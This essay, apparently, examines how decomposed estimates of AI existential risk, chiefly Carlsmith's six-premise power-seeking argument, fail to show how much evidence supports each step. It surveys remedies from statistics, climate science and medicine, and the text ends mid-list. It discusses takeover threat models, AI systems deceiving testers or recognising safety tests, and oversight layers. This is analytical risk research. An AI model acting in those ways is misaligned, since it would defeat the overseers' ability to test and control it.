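# Representing second-order uncertainty in decomposed AI risk estimates

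## What a decomposed risk estimate leaves out

A decomposed estimate is a probability calculated by dividing an event into steps, judging how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. AI risk researchers use this method to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Examples include extinction and, on most definitions, a permanent loss of human control over the future. The resulting figure is often called P(doom), and there is no standard way to calculate it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that assessors of other risks can draw on historical data, while estimates of existential risk from AI rely on theoretical argument and expert judgement about events that have never occurred.

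Decomposing a risk estimate makes it easier to argue with, since a critic can reject one step and accept the rest. But the calculation leaves out how well supported each step is. Each conditional probability in the product, called a component, is a single number, so a 40% based on years of measurement has the same effect on the result as a 40% based on an afternoon's thought. Two people could publish the same final figure on very different grounds, and a reader who saw only the figure could not tell the difference.

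### The multiplication rule and Carlsmith's six premises

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another has happened. The usual notation is P(B | A), where the bar means "given". If there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 50% chance that rain would stop a cricket match, then the chance that it rains and the match stops is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. The general rule is

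P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and it extends to any number of steps, so long as each new component takes all the earlier steps as given:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The steps may influence one another to any degree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which applies the rule to AI catastrophes, notes that it needs no assumption of independence and describes the result as "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate". The paper also shows how the calculation can go wrong, because it defines three quantities that are each conditional on the same catastrophe but not on one another. Multiplying them is valid only if they are independent given that catastrophe. The rule guarantees the arithmetic for properly conditioned components but does not address where the numbers came from.

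The best-known decomposed estimate of AI risk is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that AI systems that people have lost control of will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gives each of the argument's six premises a credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, conditional on the premises before it. The last column below shows the product of the credences up to and including that row.

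| Premise, in plain words | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
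| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to about 5% and later raised it to more than 10%. He would add "a percentage point or two" for catastrophes that involve power-seeking AI but don't fit all six premises, though he notes that differences this small are within the noise of the estimate. Critics have questioned whether people can multiply so many steps without bias, but their objection is to people's judgment and the choice of steps, not to the multiplication rule.

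A decomposed estimate need not be a single chain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has one component for the arrival of transformative AI, one for an AI takeover, and two more for failures of alignment (the AI's goals are not what its makers intended) and corrigibility (it does not accept correction). Two routes lead to doom, so the total is a sum of two products:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

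The first two components appear in both terms, so an error in either affects the whole sum. But this formula, like Carlsmith's chain, has no place to record how anyone arrived at p₁ or p₄.

### Equal numbers with unequal support

Carlsmith gives that record in his comments beside each number. The 65% for premise 1 comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which is "not discussed in this report". It draws on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert and personal opinion, and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own figures. There may be a good deal of evidence behind the number, but readers have to look elsewhere to find out. He does the same in his March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, where he calls the timing of advanced AI a really important question but leaves it to other speakers in the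 series.

The report does give an argument for premise 2. Many of the tasks people want AI to perform seem to require planning and an understanding of the world, so developers will have reason to build systems with both. Carlsmith assigns 20% to the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will perform these tasks instead, and he says he is wary of his intuitions about what a given task requires.

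Carlsmith gives Premise 3 the longest treatment, with about sixteen pages on alignment, but still finds the comparison in the premise hard to think about. He is unsure how difficult it will be to build a system that behaves safely in the conditions it actually encounters. He is also unsure how often an unsafe system would still look good enough to deploy, because testing should expose many such systems unless they deceive their testers. His 40% has to cover both doubts. Those pages contain argument rather than data, and their length is a poor guide to how firmly they support that number.

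For premise 4, he notes that early accidents may serve as warnings and that firms and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He weighs these points against the number of developers, their uneven caution, and the poor prospects for international agreement, which he compares to climate change. Premises 3 and 4 also both rest on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would tend to find power useful for pursuing them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of the thesis and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument. If Thorstad is right, two of the six components lose support together, and readers could not tell this from the separate estimates of 40% and 65%.

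On premise 5, Carlsmith notes that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and that there is a very big difference between that and disempowering everyone. He thinks the outlook would be dire once damage reached that level, with recovery possible but far from certain. In the chapter behind this premise, he says such scenarios are hard to analyze in detail because they involve too many actors and feedback loops.

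He gives premise 6 a probability of 95%, the highest of the six, though he writes, "I haven't thought about this one very much." His chapter on it runs to two pages at most and describes the moral situation as quite complex, since some AI systems might themselves deserve moral concern. The question is also partly about value, so no amount of data on how AI systems behave would settle it alone.

These comments are more candid than those in most published estimates. Carlsmith says he uses numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" is less informative and makes disagreement harder to locate. The problem arises when people quote the numbers without the comments. Premises 1 and 4 are both at 65%, and premises 3 and 5 are both at 40%, so swapping the premises within either pair leaves the product at 5.1%, even though premise 1 rests on a body of forecasting work and premise 4 on a weighing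 of incentives.

Some of his doubts concern the whole picture rather than any one premise, so notes attached to each component separately would miss them. The picture strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future of this kind usually turn out wrong. He also notes that the people he discusses the subject with are mostly people who already worry about it. He says he tried, "hazily", to work these considerations into all the numbers.

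### How far the total moves

Carlsmith gives some idea of what the total leaves out in a footnote, where his result runs from about 0.1% with low-end values for every premise to about 40% with high-end values. Sampling values at random from distributions narrows the range a little, because a random draw seldom makes every component low or every component high. He adds that such sampling misses some of the correlations between premises. If whatever makes one premise more likely than he thinks also makes the next one more likely, extreme totals are more likely than they would be with independent draws.

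In the footnote, Carlsmith also reports that his central estimate, the single number he would give if asked, varies between about 1% and 10% with his mood and whichever considerations are on his mind. Unlike the wider range, which comes from deliberately choosing inputs, this one describes how far his best guess drifts when he has learned nothing new. A tenfold drift is large for a number people quote to its first digit. Carlsmith himself concludes that nobody should put much weight on these figures, and he adds that the chance of higher risk may be more worrying than the chance of lower risk.

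### Uncertainty about the event and uncertainty about the number

A probability already expresses uncertainty, so a reader might ask what a range around it could add. *Ranges of Probabilities* presents this question as a dialogue between two election forecasters. Alice gives her candidate a 36.5% chance of winning, while Bob says 30% to 43%. Alice objects that Bob's range must reduce to its midpoint, which is her answer, because if Bob had to offer a bet and let her choose either side, he would offer it at her odds. Bob replies that he is uncertain about the probability itself.

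Both forecasters have first-order uncertainty: they do not know who will win, and 36.5% expresses that. Bob also reports second-order uncertainty, about what the probability should be. His range can mean that, with more polling data or more time, he expects to end up somewhere between 30% and 43%. This reading draws on a footnote about defining catastrophe, in which Carlsmith distinguishes being unsure what one's credence is from being unsure what it would become after six months of further thought. If a probability is only a degree of belief, the first kind of uncertainty sounds odd, since a person presumably knows what he believes, but he can still be unsure what he would believe after more thought.

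Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and a second has never been tossed and may be biased to any degree in either direction. For a single bet on the next toss, Alice's objection holds, because the right credence in heads is 0.5 for both coins and the extra knowledge about the first doesn't change the odds. Suppose we then toss each coin ten times and get seven heads from each. If every possible bias was equally plausible before any tosses, the credence in heads on the next toss is (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2), counting all of that coin's tosses. This gives 508 ÷ 1,012, or 0.502, for the first coin and 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, for the second.

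Before the extra tosses, the coins had the same balance of evidence, which is the direction the evidence points and how strongly. A credence reflects that balance. The coins differed in the weight of evidence, which is the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. Weight can grow while the balance stays the same, as it did over the first coin's 1,000 tosses. An extreme credence doesn't imply great weight either. By Carlsmith's own description, premise 6 is an example, because the balance is strongly to one side but he has given the premise very little thought.

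The coin comparison makes the weight of evidence look easier to measure than it is for premise 3. Tosses are all of one kind, so their weight is the number of tosses. The support for premise 3 consists of arguments, a few analogies and some evidence about present-day AI systems, and there is no agreed unit for adding these up.

### Ways of showing the support

Several methods are meant to restore the lost information. An evidence grade is a label or score for the amount and quality of a component's support, so premise 3's 40% might be marked "theoretical argument only". A second-order distribution replaces the 40% with a range of possible values and assigns probabilities across them. An imprecise probability gives an interval or set of values, such as 10% to 70%, without weighting the values inside it. Sensitivity analysis varies the components to see how much the total changes. In a statement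 of resilience, the assessor estimates how little a credence would shift after a stated amount of further evidence or thought.

All of these take the list of steps as given. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether those steps and their arrangement are right, and annotating each component carefully does not fix a badly chosen chain.

### What it means for a component to drive the conclusion

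Readers of a decomposed estimate usually want to know which component drives the conclusion. "Drives the conclusion" has at least three meanings, and the answer can differ depending on which is meant. Suppose a risk is the product of two components, A and B. Good data place A between 0.19 and 0.21, with a best guess of 0.20. B is a guess of 0.50 that could reasonably be anything from 0.10 to 0.90. The product of the best guesses is 0.10.

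In one sense, a component "drives" the conclusion if changing it affects the result more than changing any other component by the same amount. If raising A by 0.01 raises the product by 0.005, while raising B by 0.01 raises it by 0.002, then A drives the conclusion.

It can also mean that the component contributes most to the spread of the result. Varying A across its range moves the product only from 0.095 to 0.105. Varying B across its range moves it from 0.02 to 0.18, so B contributes far more to the spread.

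Under the third meaning, a component drives the conclusion if learning about it would change what someone does. Suppose a government will require a costly safeguard if the risk is above 1%. Even with A and B both at their lowest, the product is 0.019 (1.9%), so the safeguard goes ahead, and no discovery within these ranges would alter that. Neither component drives the decision, although B is very uncertain. Analysts would say that the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it, is zero for both. If the threshold were 5%, B would matter, because a value below 0.25 would cancel the safeguard.

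The same divergence appears in medical software. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) examines a network of linked probabilities that estimates how far a patient's disease has advanced. It calculates sensitivity values, which measure how fast an output probability changes as an input changes. One input has a sensitivity value of 2.07, so a small change in it moves the probability of one disease stage about twice as far. Another input has only small sensitivity values, but varying it still changes which stage is most likely. Someone who ranked the inputs by sensitivity value alone would have ignored it. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013), on a diagnostic system, starts from the related observation that in most decision problems, refining numbers that are already precise enough has little effect on the decision. The experiments varied the system's probabilities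 on 60 cases with known diagnoses to test whether this holds for diagnosis.

The third meaning is the hardest to apply to AI risk because published estimates are seldom tied to a specific decision. Carlsmith says explicitly that he does not address which interventions could lower the risk or how they compare with other work. To learn which of his premises is worth investigating, in the sense that the findings could change a decision, a reader must first specify the decision and the level of risk at which it would change.

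### A set of illustrative ranges

Comparing the methods requires ranges for the six premises. The ranges below are invented, solely to give every method the same inputs. Neither Carlsmith nor any other expert proposed them, and they have no authority as estimates of AI risk.

| Premise | Low | Carlsmith's figure | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
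| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Each range is centred on Carlsmith's figure. The widest are for premises 3 and 5, where he expresses the most difficulty. Premise 6 has the narrowest because a range centred on 0.95 cannot extend more than 0.05 to either side without passing 1. That narrowness fits poorly with his admission that he has hardly thought about the premise, and a reader who doubts that human disempowerment must be a catastrophe could defend a low end far below 0.90. When a calculation with these ranges makes premise 6 look unimportant, that is partly because its range is so narrow.

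The table also doesn't specify what the ends of its ranges mean. The assessor might think that the true value for premise 3 cannot be below 0.10, or that it has a one-in-twenty chance of being below 0.10. To build a second-order distribution, the assessor must choose between these meanings and also specify how probability is spread between the ends. An imprecise probability uses the ends as limits and deliberately assigns no distribution between them.

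## Checking the steps before annotating the numbers

Suppose a householder puts the chance that a burglar tries her house this year at 10%, and the chance that he then gets through the front door at 20%, which makes the risk of a break-in 2%. She is unsure about the lock, so she widens the second number to a range of 10% to 30%, and the total becomes 1% to 3%. If she has left a back window open, the real risk is close to 10%. No plausible range for the front door would have led her to that figure, because the range doesn't account for other ways in.

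Carlsmith's premises can fail in the same way. The illustrative range for premise 3 covers doubt about how hard safe systems are to build, but not structural uncertainty about whether a catastrophe requires premise 3. An assessor should deal with the structural uncertainty first.

The best-known criticism of such chains is *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, in which the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost any event look improbable by listing stages on the way to it, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage 50% and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, while Silver's 50% for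 each of the two remaining stages implied 25%. One forecast, picked because it was failing, can't show how often the method misleads. But Yudkowsky traces the fallacy to three errors, and an assessor can check for each.

### Conditioning on the earlier steps

The first error is to multiply numbers that don't take the earlier steps as given. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Before any votes, each stage taken alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

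½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%

because early wins would show which kind of candidate he was. After four wins, his chance at the fifth stage is about 90%.

People can know the rule and still fail to follow it. Yudkowsky thinks people adjust too little when they imagine a surprise, less than they would if it happened. A comment on his essay illustrates this with Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If the freezing and storage did go well, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large, successful business, which would also make revival technology more likely. Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky that all his probabilities were conditional, but the commenter doubts that anyone could adjust about thirty of them for every explanation of this kind.

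Carlsmith lists this bias among his own cautions, and some evidence suggests that he allowed for it. When he restates the argument without premise 2, he lowers the figure for alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%, because unsafe systems would be less attractive to deploy if the incentives were weak. His figure for premise 5 is more doubtful. Nate Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had been considering revising premise 5 to reflect a stronger link with premise 4. Raising it from 40% to, say, 60% would increase the total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

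A practical way to run this check is to write down, before choosing each number, what else would probably be true if all the earlier steps had happened. Carlsmith suggests very rapid growth in AI capabilities and general incompetence in society's response as possible shared causes, and he would make such a cause a separate premise. He also notes that two steps can be unrelated in the world but linked in someone's beliefs. The date when advanced AI arrives has little to do with how hard alignment is, but learning that pessimists were right about one would be a reason to trust them more on the other.

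### Routes the chain omits

The product of the six premises' probabilities covers only futures in which all six premises are true. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Developers might accidentally deploy an unsafe system that never looked attractive to deploy. A system that lacks one of the three abilities in premise 1 might seek power anyway.

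To estimate what the chain misses, an assessor can sort the remaining futures by the first premise that fails:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + the sum, over every premise, of P(that premise fails first) × P(catastrophe | that premise fails first)

On Carlsmith's numbers, premise 1 fails first in 35% of futures, premise 2 in 13%, premise 3 in 31.2%, and one of the last three in 15.7%. In his replies to Soares, he says the main candidates for scenarios his premises miss are weak incentives and cases where alignment is easy but people fail at it anyway. Premise 2 or 3 fails first in those futures, which make up 44.2% of the total. A 3% chance of catastrophe within them would add 1.3 percentage points, close to the one or two points he adds by judgement. To match the 5.1% from the main chain, that chance would have to be about 12%. Carlsmith doesn't believe the omitted scenarios contribute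 that much, because he thinks nearly any story of AI catastrophe includes most of his premises.

Adding routes can itself inflate the estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns. An assessor who lists ten independent routes and gives each a probability of only 5% gets about 40% overall. If people are reluctant to go below 5% for anything they can picture, a longer list will always produce a higher risk estimate.

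### The number of steps

The remaining error on Yudkowsky's list is the preference for middling probabilities. Soares argues that an assessor who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worries that it comes mostly from the method.

An appendix to Carlsmith's report offers a partial test of whether the number of steps drives the answer. It compresses the argument into three premises: the systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. Halving the number of steps did not raise the total considerably, as it should have if that number were driving the answer. The short version's total is actually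 slightly too low. This version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every future in the long version and some others, and its total should be at least the long version's 5.1%.

The test is weak, however, because Carlsmith already knew his six-premise answer and tried to keep the versions consistent. He doubts that the exercise does much to reduce bias. An estimate from someone who started with three premises and had never seen the six-premise version would be better evidence.

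Soares's own quick estimates gave a 77% chance of catastrophe with three steps and 69% with six. He predicted a drop, but this one is far smaller than the gap between him and Carlsmith. Other reviewers' answers also suggest that six steps leave plenty of room for disagreement. Nine of them gave a number for every premise, and the products range from about 0.00002% to 44%. Using more steps still lowers the total for people who avoid high probabilities, since someone who never goes above 90% on any step can get at most about 53% from six.

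Carlsmith answers the general charge by arguing that some claims really do have many parts. The prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them deserves a very low probability, and merging its parts into one step would only hide the reason. He considers three premises close to the minimum for AI catastrophe, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. No rule determines the right number of steps, but estimating the same risk with a shorter and a longer chain at least shows whether the number of steps changes the result. It can also affect sensitivity analysis, because splitting a component can change its rank.

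### A chain of things that must go right

Carlsmith also restates the argument in positive terms. In the three-premise version, he gives a 35% chance that the systems won't be feasible. If they are feasible, he gives a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build. If safe ones are much harder to build, he gives an 80% chance that no catastrophic disempowerment follows. Together, these put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 95%.

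Soares objects that this is the same chain in different words. Any one of the three good outcomes is enough to save humanity, so moderate probabilities for each step raise the estimated chance of survival, toward 7 in 8 for three steps and 63 in 64 for six. A genuine reversal would list things that must all go right. His example requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Soares offers the numbers as an illustration and says they aren't his own.

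Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that people might survive without all three. If they had a 30% chance of surviving whenever at least one was missing, the total chance of survival would be 22.5% + 0.30 × 77.5%, or about 45.8%. The reversed chain therefore omits routes too, in this case routes to safety. This also explains how one person could give 5% to a chain of failures and 22.5% to a chain of successes. The other 72.5% covers futures where at least one thing on each list doesn't happen, and neither chain determines how those futures end.

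Another reviewer of the report, a forecaster, had a related complaint about what it estimates. The reviewer wanted the chance of reaching a stable state in which nobody will deploy AI systems that disempower humanity, similar to a position in a strategy game from which a player is likely to win. Thinking about one dangerous system at a time makes it easy to forget how many developers would each have to behave well. In the reviewer's view, very high probabilities for some premises may be justified, even though they feel overconfident. The reviewer's own six probabilities multiply to 30%. Carlsmith agreed that the report could put more emphasis on the need for such a state, but he thought that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would bring in too many other issues, including human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI.

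Running both kinds of chain before attaching ranges is worthwhile, because the choice between them also affects the median once each component has a distribution.

### Survival stories and overlapping layers

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), build an estimate around the ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so. If neither happens, alignment may give powerful systems goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or oversight may let people detect and disable the dangerous ones. These are four layers of protection, and doom requires every layer to fail:

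P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | neither plateau, alignment fails)

If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% per layer it is 66%, and at 90% it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues use the model to show how much confidence optimism requires. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment or oversight at least a combined 75% chance to keep doom below 5%. The model focuses on survival, but it still calculates doom by multiplying the probabilities of successive failures. Moderate numbers therefore lower the result, as they do in Carlsmith's report, so this isn't the reversal Soares asked for.

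Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that forgetting a survival story makes an estimate based on survival stories too high, while forgetting a route to catastrophe makes a traditional estimate too low. He treats the two methods as upper and lower bounds and recommends combining them. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle and are willing to add a fifth story, in which many powerful AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They argue that a host who has listed the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party will seldom find that the friend stayed away for some other reason.

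That comparison assumes experience with parties, and nobody has similar experience with advanced AI. The bounds also hold only if the component numbers are right and both estimates concern the same event. Carlsmith's 5.1% is for power-seeking AI by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and include misuse by terrorists. The true risk therefore need not lie between 5.1% and 6.25%.

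Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, asks whether 50% per layer is a fair way to express ignorance. People would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of oversight methods depend on alignment, then once alignment fails, oversight's chance of success falls from 50% to 25% and the probability of doom rises to 9.4%. Grossi then adds a third group of methods that depend on a research ban. Two of the three groups have already failed by the time oversight is needed, so oversight's chance of success falls to 16.7% and the probability of doom rises to 10.4%.

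| Assumption | First three layers | Oversight | Unlisted stories | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer equally likely to work or fail | 50% each | 50% | none | 6.25% |
| Half of oversight methods need aligned AI | 50% each | 25% | none | 9.4% |
| A third need aligned AI and a third need a ban | 50% each | 16.7% | none | 10.4% |
| One catch-all for other survival stories | 50% each | 50% | one at 50% | 3.1% |
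| The catch-all turns out to contain four stories | 50% each | 50% | four at 50% each | 0.39% |

Grossi acknowledges that his argument relies on the controversial principle of assigning equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. His result also depends on how finely he divides the methods. With more groups that fail alongside the earlier layers, the probability of doom would rise toward 12.5%. An assessor who had already considered the overlap and still gave oversight 50% would have nothing to correct. The argument is more useful as a reminder to condition properly than as support for 9.4% or 10.4%.

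His objection to the catch-all is harder to answer. Cappelen and colleagues suggest a category for other survival stories, but by definition nobody knows what is in it. Counting it as four stories rather than one changes the answer eightfold, as the last two rows show, and no evidence favours either count. Grossi concludes that the probability of doom can only be stated by assuming a value for the catch-all. Carlsmith faces the same problem when he adds a point or two for omitted routes, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". An assessor can still report the product for the listed routes and give the allowance for unlisted ones separately, so that readers can substitute their own.

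Grossi adds that attempts at one layer can damage another. If a ban cut research funding and powerful AI emerged anyway, the methods for controlling it might be out of date. Oversight would then be less likely to work than if nobody had tried a ban, but the model treats both cases as "no ban".

### Events in either order

Carlsmith's chain does not explicitly include the possibility that researchers solve alignment after dangerous AI becomes feasible but before it causes a catastrophe. A health-economics modeller tested how much this matters by rebuilding the chain as a race between an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, and disasters from other causes, using dates from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. The median date was between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment, so a model that used only the medians would place the solution shortly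 after the catastrophe. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to be solved first. The simulation drew dates from the survey thousands of times and recorded which event came first. It kept the probability of each step fixed, so that only the structure changed.

With a fixed order, the risk of catastrophe from AI outside human control was 9.8%. When the events could happen in either order, it fell by about a third, to 6.7%. Part of that drop came from other disasters happening first. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, which its creator concedes is probably unrealistic. And a chain of conditional probabilities could give the right answer without simulating dates if the assessor considered the time available when choosing each number. Carlsmith does mention, under premise 3, that 50 years is a long time to make progress. The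 result supports the claim that assumptions about timing can matter as much as the numbers more strongly than it supports any particular correction to his 5.1%.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even after these checks, the chain may be wrong in a way nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a formula for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

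P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A published estimate supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the model is right. Suppose a reader has 80% trust in the six-premise model, which gives 5.1%, and thinks the risk would be 10% if the model is wrong. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.80 × 5.1% + 0.20 × 10%, or 6.1%. If the risk would be only 1% when the model is wrong, the overall estimate is 4.3%. A reader who distrusts the model therefore can't tell from that alone whether to raise or lower the published figure. With 80% trust, the overall estimate can be anywhere from 4.1%, if catastrophe is impossible when the model is wrong, to 24.1%, if it is certain.

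The correction matters most for very small estimates, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues imagine a reported risk of one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. For the reviewer whose six numbers multiply to 0.00002%, 99% trust in that product and a 1% risk if it is wrong give a total of about 0.01%, some 500 times higher.

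Ord and colleagues make P(A) easier to judge by asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. In Carlsmith's argument, the instrumental convergence thesis is part of the theory, and the choice of six premises is part of the model. The calculation is only a short multiplication, but even short calculations can contain errors. For example, Cappelen and colleagues give a range for doom of roughly 24% to 81% for survival chances between 5% and 25% at each of four layers. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

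An assessor who uses the formula has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's six numbers already include some allowance for his distrust of specific visions of the future, so lowering P(A) for that reason may count it again. A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt, but only to the extent that its flaws are independent of the first one's. Carlsmith's three-premise version adds little because he wrote both versions from the same picture of how AI might go wrong.

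## Grading the evidence behind each component

Once an assessor has settled the steps of a chain, the simplest way to show how well each number is supported is to put an evidence grade beside it. One component might read "40%, weak evidence" and the next "40%, strong evidence". Several fields have graded evidence for decades, and AI risk assessors can borrow their rules, which separate the amount and quality of evidence from the direction it points.

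### Keynes's weight of argument

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but either way it adds weight, which Keynes described as "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He doubted that weight could be measured in general, and thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases.

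Karl Popper's paradox of ideal evidence rests on the same point. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's “Weight of Arguments”*, describes someone who knows nothing about a coin and gives heads a probability of 0.5. After learning that 3,000 tosses produced 1,500 heads, this person still gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. On a standard definition, evidence is relevant to a claim only if it changes the claim's probability, so the 3,000 tosses would count as irrelevant, which seems absurd. Similarly, a researcher could study premise 3 of an AI risk estimate for five years, end at 40% again, and publish a number that doesn't reflect the added evidence.

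In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James Joyce offers an explanation of what evidence changes when a credence stays the same. A credence in heads is an average over the biases the coin might have. If every bias is equally plausible at the start, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the possible biases lie from that average, is about 29 percentage points. After 1,500 heads in 3,000 tosses, the average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.9 points because the evidence has ruled out most of the biases. This explanation works well for coins because a coin has a real bias that the tosses give evidence about. It is harder to say what the corresponding quantity would be for premise 6, which is partly a moral claim.

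Keynes also held that new relevant evidence always adds weight. Peden sides with critics who reject this, and borrows a poker example from one of them, Brian Weatherson. Before a player observes an opponent, the chance that the opponent has a straight flush is 40 in 2,598,960. The opponent's expression, tone of voice and history of bluffing are all relevant, but they can leave the player with a much vaguer idea of the opponent's hand. Peden's other example is a homeopathic medicine that seems to have good studies behind it until someone discovers that the tests never took place. The discovery is relevant evidence, but it reduces the total support. Safety tests on AI systems could similarly lose some of their value if it emerged that the systems had recognised the tests. An assessor should therefore be prepared to lower a grade as well as raise it.

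Peden defends a measure of weight proposed by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, which is 1 minus the width of the interval of probabilities that the evidence supports. An interval from 0.47 to 0.53 has a weight of 0.94, and an interval from 0 to 1 has a weight of 0. Applied to the illustrative ranges, the measure would give premise 6 a weight of 0.9, the highest of the six, and premise 3 a weight of 0.4. This ranking is backwards, because Carlsmith wrote at length about premise 3 and had hardly thought about premise 6. Kyburg derives his intervals from frequency data, under strict rules about which data to use, but a range chosen by judgement can be narrow for reasons unrelated to evidence, so the assessor has to grade the support directly.

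### Scales from other fields

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has its authors rate evidence and agreement separately. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) classifies evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type (data, theory, models or expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency. Agreement is low, medium or high. Authors use the two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement, but no formula determines it, so two teams may give different levels to the same pair of ratings.

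The IPCC guidance has a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Authors may leave out the confidence level beside a probability only when their confidence is high or very high. Under that rule, the 40% for premise 3 would need a confidence level beside it. For findings that depend on other findings, as every component after the first does, the guidance suggests that authors consider grading the cause and the effect independently. There can be good evidence about what would follow from an event and very little about whether the event will happen.

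Medical reviewers mostly use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then take off one or two levels for each serious problem they find, and GRADE lists five kinds:

- bias in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistent results
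- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question
- imprecise estimates
- signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished

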